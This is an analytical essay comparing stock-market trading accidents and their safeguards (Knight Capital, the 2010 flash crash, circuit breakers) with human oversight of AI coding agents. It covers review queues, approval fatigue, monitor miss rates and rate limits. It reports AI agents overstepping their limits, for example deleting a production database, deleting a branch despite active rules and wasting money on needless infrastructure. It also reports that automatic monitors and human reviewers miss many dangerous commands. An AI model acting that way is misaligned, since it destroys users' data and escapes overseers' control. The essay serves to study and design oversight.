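AI agents are slow compared with the programs that trade shares. By 2010 many firms were trading in thousandths of a second, so stock markets have a much longer record than AI agents do of fast accidents and of rules for containing them. Two American cases are especially well documented, and neither involved a language model. In 2012, faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs that were mostly working as designed helped push the US stock market down 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes.

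### The eighth server

Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The main account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

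In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The new code used the same setting that had once switched on the old code, so turning on that setting started the old code on the eighth server.

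At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error. The emails named the router and the old code, and 97 of them arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had 89 minutes to fix the fault before it lost any money. As at Hugging Face, where an alert failed to page anyone, the software had detected the problem, but the people who could have acted on it did not know.

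### Ten million dollars a minute

Once trading began, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

If the losses built up evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

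The losses probably did not build up evenly, because Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began running the old code too. If this happened after 20 minutes, and each of the eight servers then sent orders at the first server's rate, the first five minutes would account for only about 2% of the loss, or roughly $10 million. An early stop would then have saved even more than if the losses had built up evenly.

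Speed clearly caused most of this harm. According to the SEC, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The average loss per trade was about $115. An AI agent making the same bad trades one at a time, at the median command rate on the Harvard cluster, would have made about 159 of them in 45 minutes and lost about $18,000. Matching the router would have taken about 25,000 such agents. Knight's mistake would have been small if its router had been slower, whereas a slower agent would still have deleted the PocketOS database.

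### Why nobody stopped the router sooner

Knight's senior staff noticed a problem early in the 45 minutes. They saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Knight would have lost far less money if the team had disconnected the router first and investigated afterwards.

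Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in that account. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $148 million a minute and would have passed the limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to the router, so orders continued. A connected limit might have kept the loss to about $140,000, although a limit that low could have blocked legitimate trades on other days.

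Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake at the market open and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not check more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### The fall and recovery on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini, which lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline, and the SEC official Gregg Berman described how buyers disappeared. The table combines the two accounts. Its last column shows how many contracts traders were offering to buy across all prices.

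| Time in New York | What happened | Contracts wanted by buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | Trading opened | about 100,000 |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | Buyers were withdrawing quickly | 15,000 |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini | about 1,000 |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumed and prices stabilised | |
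| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price | |

The E-mini fell 5.1% between 2:32 and the pause, nearly all of it in the last three and a half minutes. It then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes.

An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange triggered the five-second pause. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (IFM, 2011). A program can post a new offer to buy in five seconds, which is too little time for a person to assess a market.

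The pause applied only to futures, and many individual stocks kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

### How the programs made one another worse

The mutual fund company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This method is usually cautious, because it spreads out a large order and sells more only when the market is busy. Its weakness is that volume can rise without more people wanting to hold the contracts.

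Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, buy some of those contracts and resell them to one another. This raises volume to 80,000 contracts a minute, so the program now sells 7,200 a minute, even though there are no more buyers willing to hold the contracts than before. These numbers are invented, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. Berman (2010) says in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the program sold much faster than anyone might have expected, and that buyers could not keep up.

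Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many trading firms then stopped trading or cut back, because they had reached their own limits on losses or positions and their staff did not know whether the prices were real or a data error. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. Berman compares the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Automatic stops can therefore make a crash worse if each firm has its own and they trigger at different times.

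None of these programs alone would have caused the crash. Without the others, trading volume would have been lower, so the selling program would have sold more slowly. A firm that stopped trading on an ordinary day would have had little effect on the market.

### Disputes over the cause

Some people doubt that one sell order could have had such a large effect. Traders generally exchanged several million E-mini contracts a day then, so the order's 75,000 contracts were at most a few per cent of a day's trading. About half of them were sold after 2:45, while prices were recovering. Berman answers that the order mattered because of how other traders' programs reacted to it, and that those reactions took a few minutes to spread through the market.

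Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders, who were widely blamed for the flash crash, made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as prices fell, but did not cause it. One author had worked for the CFTC, and the joint report drew on an early version of the paper, so the two are not independent.

In 2015, US authorities named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders about supply or demand, without intending to complete them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but that does not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he did. They examined every order at millisecond intervals and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They support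 the joint report's explanation.

Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that the five-second pause caused the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. Reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label them as late. Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, because of the pause, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call their idea preliminary, and researchers cannot test the two explanations separately using a single crash.

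### The rules that followed

US markets now have several layers of protection, which act at different points.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate, or that would take a firm over its capital limit | The broker's software blocks the order before it reaches an exchange |
| Price band | A sharp move in the price of one stock | Trades outside the band cannot take place, and trading pauses if the price stays at its edge |
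| Market-wide halt | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

The SEC adopted its pre-trade limits, known as the Market Access Rule, six months after the flash crash. Exchanges also began to pause trading in any large stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, and later replaced these pauses with price bands. Berman warned that the bands treat the symptom but not necessarily the cause.

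US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash did not trigger one. The exchanges revised the thresholds in 2012, and a fall like that of 6 May 2010 would probably now trigger the 7% halt. Exchanges added kill switches after Knight's failure. A kill switch can stop further trades but cannot undo those already made, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it.

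### Whether the limits work

The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but the staff had not considered a router malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate. Knight later paid $12 million, about what it had lost in an average 70 seconds of the malfunction, in what SEC (2013) calls its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows that a rule can fail if firms do not connect their limits to the systems that send orders. It is much harder to say how often the rule succeeds, because an order that a broker's software blocks does not cause a public accident.

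There is more evidence on market-wide halts, which stopped trading on four days in March 2020 as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchanges and trading firms conclude that the halts "worked as intended" and seem to have calmed trading. Prices moved less from second to second soon after trading resumed.

The halts did not stop the market from falling. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed more than 7% down, below the level that had triggered the halt. The bad news was real, and a halt is only supposed to give traders time to absorb it, so these falls don't by themselves show that the halts failed. But nobody knows what would have happened without them. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, sees no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts, and thinks it would probably have been fine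 without them (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

One of the halts, on 16 March, came one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had begun trading. The futures exchange was slower to halt than the stock exchanges because its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays.

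Price bands worked much less well on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell steeply at the opening, and trading was halted 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many stocks and trade like a single share. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half the stocks these funds held, which made it hard to tell what the funds were worth. The funds' prices fell sharply and set off more halts.

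An SEC study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. But they cannot explain all of it, because a large fund that holds Nasdaq stocks was also extremely volatile, even though all of those stocks opened on time.

The prospect of a halt can also make traders sell sooner, because they do not want to be stuck with shares they cannot sell. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 with a threshold of only 5%. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

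Chen and his colleagues looked for the same magnet effect in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They found that as prices approached a threshold, volatility and trading increased and further falls became more likely. However, researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an international trade association, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

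Both findings have weaknesses. A market that has already fallen 6% is likely to be volatile whether or not a halt is near. WFE studied only four halts, and it represents the businesses that run them. The Chinese case is the most striking, but China's market was already more volatile than America's, so a 5% threshold would have been easy to reach even without a magnet effect. Chen recommends wider thresholds in volatile markets and triggers based on signs of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price.

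### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Trading is centralised on exchanges, which makes it unusually easy to stop. In March 2020, a few organisations sent messages that halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option. AI agents' actions don't all pass through a central system like this. The PocketOS agent sent its command to a hosting company, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked across the systems of several businesses. Automatic stops for AI agents would therefore have to work in many places at once.

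Trading programs' actions are also very uniform. Every order has a price and a quantity, and software can check both against a limit before the order goes out. But an agent's command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on what is in the folder, and may look the same in both cases.

Markets can cancel some trades afterwards. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts of March 2020 had begun. Knight's loss shows that cancellation has limits. But a bad trade leaves a record of who owes what to whom, and money can usually put it right, whereas the copying of private data can't be cancelled.

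Losses are also easy to measure in a market. A firm can calculate its position every second, and a 7% fall in an index means the same to everyone. No similar figure measures the damage an agent is doing to a company's records, particularly if its owner wanted some of the changes.

Prices can recover without anyone setting out to repair them. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell 36% during the flash crash and rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes, because traders could make money by buying them cheaply. People have no similar profit incentive to restore a stranger's deleted database.

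## How many agent actions a person can review

Brokers and exchanges check orders with software because people are too slow. Makers of AI agents have mostly asked users to check the agents' actions themselves. Often the agent shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. A slow reviewer matters less with approval prompts, because the agent can't take the action until it gets an answer. An agent under live supervision keeps acting, so a supervisor who leaves for ten minutes misses about 35 actions at the median rate on the Harvard cluster.

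### A queue with one reviewer

If an agent takes 212 actions an hour, the median command rate on the Harvard cluster, and 5% of them need approval, it generates 10.6 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends an average of two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour, which looks like enough for nearly three agents.

The standard model of a queue with a single server assumes that requests arrive at random, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that most decisions are quick while a few take much longer. Under those assumptions:

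average hours from request to decision = 1 ÷ (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

Two agents send 21.2 requests an hour, 8.8 fewer than the reviewer can handle, so the average time from request to answer is 1 ÷ 8.8 hours, or about 7 minutes. The reviewer is free 29% of the time, but requests tend to bunch, and about seven in ten arrive while the reviewer is still dealing with an earlier one.

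| Agents | Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time needed | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 35% | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 21.2 | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 31.8 | 106% | grows without end |

With three agents, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them. The shortfall is only 1.8 requests an hour, but it accumulates, and after a 40-hour week an average of at least 72 requests are unanswered.

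The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check whose fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in the company's own work. If a person had to review all of those, one agent would send 18 requests an hour, and a second would overwhelm the reviewer. If only 1% of actions needed approval, one reviewer could handle 12 agents, which would wait an average of 13 minutes for a decision. Adding two more agents would push the average wait to over three hours, because it rises steeply as the reviewer runs out of spare capacity.

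The model also assumes that agents do other work while they wait. An agent that stops at every prompt can have only one request in the queue, so the backlog never exceeds the number of agents. But ten such agents would each spend about 72% of their time waiting for a decision. Together they could take at most 600 actions an hour, fewer than three agents could take without interruption. Faster agents would not help, because the reviewer's speed limits their output.

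### What a 97% acceptance rate shows

Reviewers can avoid a backlog by approving requests without reading them, so an overloaded reviewer may look efficient. At ten seconds a request, one person can approve 360 an hour, enough for more than 30 agents.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many people were approving by reflex.

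The acceptance rate alone cannot show how carefully users review an agent's actions. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 requests include five dangerous commands. A careful user might reject those five and another 25 for ordinary reasons, such as a clumsy approach. A careless user might reject 30 at random. Both would accept 97% of the requests, but the careless user would catch, on average, only 0.15 of the five dangerous commands.

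Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, 13 times the rate at which they reject single commands. People do seem to read the request when the agent asks about something substantial. But many of the rejected plans were probably safe, and the user just wanted the task done differently. Approving a plan also doesn't check the commands that follow, although Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to act as if it does.

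The acceptance rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. If these users exempted mostly routine commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier than average, and the 97% acceptance rate would be more worrying. But people who leave the prompts on may also be more careful than those who don't.

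### Dangerous commands planted among the prompts

Planting a dangerous command and seeing who stops it is a much better test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, in place of the real one.

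Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, the finished version of Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the queue example, a reviewer overseeing two agents would reach 50 prompts in less than two and a half hours. The reviewer would still answer requests within about seven minutes, but at the testers' rate would miss about 19 out of 20 dangerous commands.

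Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at stake has more reason to read each prompt. The decline over a session may also be partly due to who was left, since testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic sells these agents and was arguing for a change that lets them run for longer. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

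Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and a model graded the harm.

Auto mode is also far from reliable. Willison points out that it let through 11% of the planted commands. The version Anthropic described in March missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

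On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Claude Code goes back to approval prompts if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Many users will therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them will come after something has gone wrong.

### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues think that better prompts alone will not solve the problem, because supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Someone using an agent is trying to finish a task while also supervising. After enough prompts, people stop paying attention and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests.

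The longer-term worry is that reviewers will lose skill. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system can do more by itself, and so become less able to take over when it fails. A developer who has not written any of the code for months may struggle to tell whether a command will damage it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reinforce that style, which would make mistakes even harder to spot. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

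Their paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment. The evidence it reviews is stronger for fatigue and over-reliance than for any effect of speed. Much of the research concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation, and the paper describes no study that varied an agent's speed and counted how many errors its supervisors caught. Anthropic's test suggests an indirect link, since a faster agent will tire people sooner if the number of prompts is what tires them.

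Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of adaptation. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

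That may be a sensible way to supervise routine work, but it may not prevent serious accidents. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were directing the work, and nobody tested whether they would have noticed a destructive command. They would also have had to notice it very quickly, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

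### Slowing agents down to suit the reviewer

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes that organisations set "reviewer capacity thresholds". An organisation decides how many requests one reviewer can handle in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It then tracks how long requests wait, how long the reviewer spends on each and how often the reviewer says no. If the load goes over the limit, the system slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers.

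In the queue example, an organisation might limit requests to 21.2 an hour, the load from two agents. When a third agent starts, the system could slow all three to about 141 actions an hour. The average time to a decision would stay at seven minutes, and the three agents would do the work of two. Pausing one agent would have the same effect on the queue. If a second reviewer took requests from the same queue, all three agents could run at full speed and the average would fall to under three minutes.

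Choosing the limit is hard. The speed of answers is a poor guide, because a reviewer who approves everything in ten seconds appears to have spare capacity. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors among the requests and comparing how many the reviewer catches under a normal workload with how many people catch when they have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the same kind of test, and say that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend sharing long supervision jobs between people and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for review.

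Capping reviewers' workload cannot help much if they perform poorly from the start. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A limit of 50 prompts a day per reviewer would avoid the worst of the decline, but review would still be a weak safeguard. A single agent would also use up one reviewer's daily limit in under five hours.

Limits on a reviewer's load also raise practical problems. A company that buys agents to save time will be tempted to raise the limit whenever it slows the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from approval, but a developer working alone with an agent is both the reviewer and the person who benefits. They also admit that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving each prompt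 open longer. Reid and colleagues give no figure for a sustainable load, and it is not yet known how well such limits work in practice.

Asking for approval less often is probably more promising. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review the serious ones. This depends on authorising some classes of action in advance. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. If only those needed approval, each agent would send 1.7 requests an hour, and one reviewer could look after 12 agents with an average time of about six minutes. A person who sees only serious requests may also read them more carefully. But Claude classified the calls, and wrongly sorting a command like the PocketOS deletion as reversible could do a lot of damage.

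### Short runs and patient users

Many organisations already limit how many steps an agent takes without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular or trial use. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment.

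Short runs make each review easier, but reviews may still be frequent. If a step is roughly one action, an agent working continuously at the Harvard rate takes ten steps in just under three minutes, so it would need a person 21 times an hour. That is as often as the two agents in the queue example combined. The surveyed systems may have avoided this because their agents worked only when someone gave them a task.

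Users also tolerated slow responses. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of the systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, including 17% with no set limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times as fast as people doing the same work. Only five teams needed answers in real time, for example in spoken conversations with customers.

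This weakens the case that human review is too slow to be practical. A task that needs five approvals, one after another, would spend about 34 minutes waiting in the two-agent queue. That delay is too long for a telephone call but hardly matters for a report due the next morning. For much of this work, an organisation could slow its agents down and still get the benefits it bought them for.

The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data covers April to November 2025. Newer figures from Anthropic suggest that short runs were still typical in early 2026, though the longest were growing. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, long enough for two or three actions at the Harvard rate. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, long enough for about 160 actions.

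Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These percentages come from Claude's own classification, and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's system. The August change of default has probably made unattended runs longer.

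### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Europe's main legal duty to supervise AI systems comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to spot anomalies, override the system and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

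These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Article 14 sets no response time and no limit on how many actions one person may supervise. It requires only that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight is ineffective if reviewers miss most planted errors, but the article does not require anyone to test reviewers by planting errors.

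The only specific number applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. An organisation generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This rule doubles the labour needed for each decision, so if each person can check 30 matches an hour, two people together can confirm only 30 an hour.

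Many agents will fall outside Article 14. The high-risk areas listed by the European Commission include critical infrastructure, education and employment, so the article is much more likely to cover an agent that screens job applicants than one that repairs software. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build in oversight measures or specify them for its customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly oblige those customers to carry out the specified measures. Customers must assign competent people to oversee the system, but those people could still face far more requests than they can read.

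### Incident reports due in 15 days or 72 hours

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these are much too long to help anyone interrupt an agent. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), allows 72 hours. Those hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

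At 212 actions an hour, one agent can take about 15,000 actions in 72 hours and 76,000 in 15 days. Detecting the incident takes additional time. At Hugging Face, the recovered actions spanned nearly 108 hours, so even a 72-hour deadline counted from the first action would have passed about a day and a half before the last one.

The deadlines make more sense as a way to learn from incidents. A report to California must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly, and a developer can do this properly only after some investigation. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. The new office in New York will also publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

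One California deadline could help limit harm in progress. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The authority might then be able to warn or evacuate people, but stopping the system would still be up to whoever runs it.

A shorter deadline can also help other companies avoid similar accidents. Another Railway customer had a similar loss 11 days before the PocketOS accident, so a public report within 72 hours could have warned PocketOS in time. A report on the fifteenth day would have come four days too late. Neither state's law is aimed at accidents of that size, though. California's is meant for catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California also exempts individual reports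 from its public records law, so other companies may have to wait for the annual summary to learn what happened.

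## Limits that work before a person can respond

Reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands and incident reports arrive days later, so much of the protection has to be in place before an agent starts work. A company can decide in advance what an agent may do, how often, and how much it may affect, and have software enforce those limits. These are ordinary engineering limits, like the fuse in a plug, and they work the same way whether the agent has made a mistake or an outsider is steering it.

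### The action envelope

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to decide which actions need a person's approval. Someone who will answer for the results defines an action envelope, the set of actions a machine may take at full speed without approval. A supervisor can still step in, and people check a sample of these actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval. If one cannot wait, the machine is not able to take it.

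An action belongs in the envelope only if people can undo it within a time the organisation can tolerate. Ghanem treats this as the most important of five criteria. Three others are how bad a wrong action would be, whether an independent check can tell if the action was right, and whether an attacker could influence the information it is based on.

The fifth criterion compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to make it. If a review takes two minutes and the harm will be complete in ten seconds, approval cannot work. In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, nobody needed the volume gone that afternoon, so waiting for a person would have done almost no harm.

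Ghanem applies the criteria to common tasks in software security.

| Action | How much freedom the machine gets |
|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts and removing duplicates | Acts without supervision |
| Blocking a suspicious source, with a block that expires by itself | Acts inside the envelope |
| Cutting a live server off from the network | Acts inside the envelope if automatic restoration exists and has passed a test; otherwise a person approves each case |
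| Changing code that handles logins | A person approves each change |
| Changing the envelope, or retraining the model | A person decides |

A command's category can change when the system around it changes. Deleting a volume is too dangerous for the envelope if the data disappears immediately, but may be acceptable if the hosting company keeps the data for a week. A company that wants its agents to work faster can therefore make more actions reversible instead of asking reviewers to approve requests more quickly.

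Ghanem predicts that when agents take very many actions, checking a sample of the actions they take within well-designed limits will catch more mistakes than asking for approval each time. In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, which supports the part of the prediction about approval. Sampling works well only for repeated mistakes. If people check 2% of actions at random, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that an agent makes 100 times, but only a 2% chance of seeing an error it makes once. They also see errors only after they happen, so sampling is acceptable only for errors they can undo.

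The proposal is an argument and reports no experiment. Each organisation also decides for itself what counts as a severe consequence or a fast enough recovery, so two companies could follow the proposal and still give their agents very different powers.

Software outside the agent must enforce an envelope, because the agent may fail to follow written rules. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, describes a case in which Claude Code showed 14 rules as active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a project). Zheng and colleagues recommend enforcing limits at the operating system level. They warn that checking only the agent's commands is not enough, because a script can have the same effect as a forbidden command.

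Several more familiar limits can keep actions within the envelope's bounds. Each mainly reduces one term of the harm formula.

| Limit | Term it reduces | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or spending cap | Action rate | A single action with great reach |
| Narrow permissions | Harm per action | Mistakes inside the permitted area |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Harm per action | Leaked data, and changes made since the last backup |
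| Limit on agents running at once | Number of agents | Whatever one agent can do alone |
| Automatic stop | Response time | Harm before the trigger, and harm the trigger does not measure |

### Rate limits and spending caps

The figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* work out to about 466 files a second. At that rate, a script running unnoticed for five minutes in a larger project could delete about 140,000 files. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would limit the loss to 500 files, and the script would need more than 23 hours to delete 140,000.

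The cap has to count deleted files, not commands. The agent launched the script with one command, so a limit on its commands would not have slowed the deletions. The cap should also cover every agent that uses the same storage, because 100 agents with separate caps of 100 files a minute could still delete 50,000 in five minutes.

Deciding whose activity to count together can be hard. Zheng and colleagues point out that on a shared cluster, each tool call starts a new process and one user may run several agents, so neither the process nor the account is a suitable unit. A limit low enough to contain a flood of requests may also slow down legitimate work. At 100 deletions a minute, removing the 7,332 files the developer did want to delete would have taken 73 minutes. An agent that hits a limit may keep retrying and add to the load, so the refusal should include an instruction to wait or combine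 requests.

A rate limit mostly gives people more time to notice a problem. A script limited to deleting 100 files a minute could still delete 84,000 over a 14-hour night. A company can also limit the total, for instance by letting an agent delete 1,000 files before a person has to approve more. The loss then stops at 1,000 files, however long the agent runs unwatched.

Total limits are also better at catching slow waste. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that wasted $2,400 over six months by setting up an enterprise-grade database for a 35-megabyte dataset. That is about $13 a day, so an alarm for sudden spending would probably have missed it. A total budget of $500 would have run out in less than six weeks.

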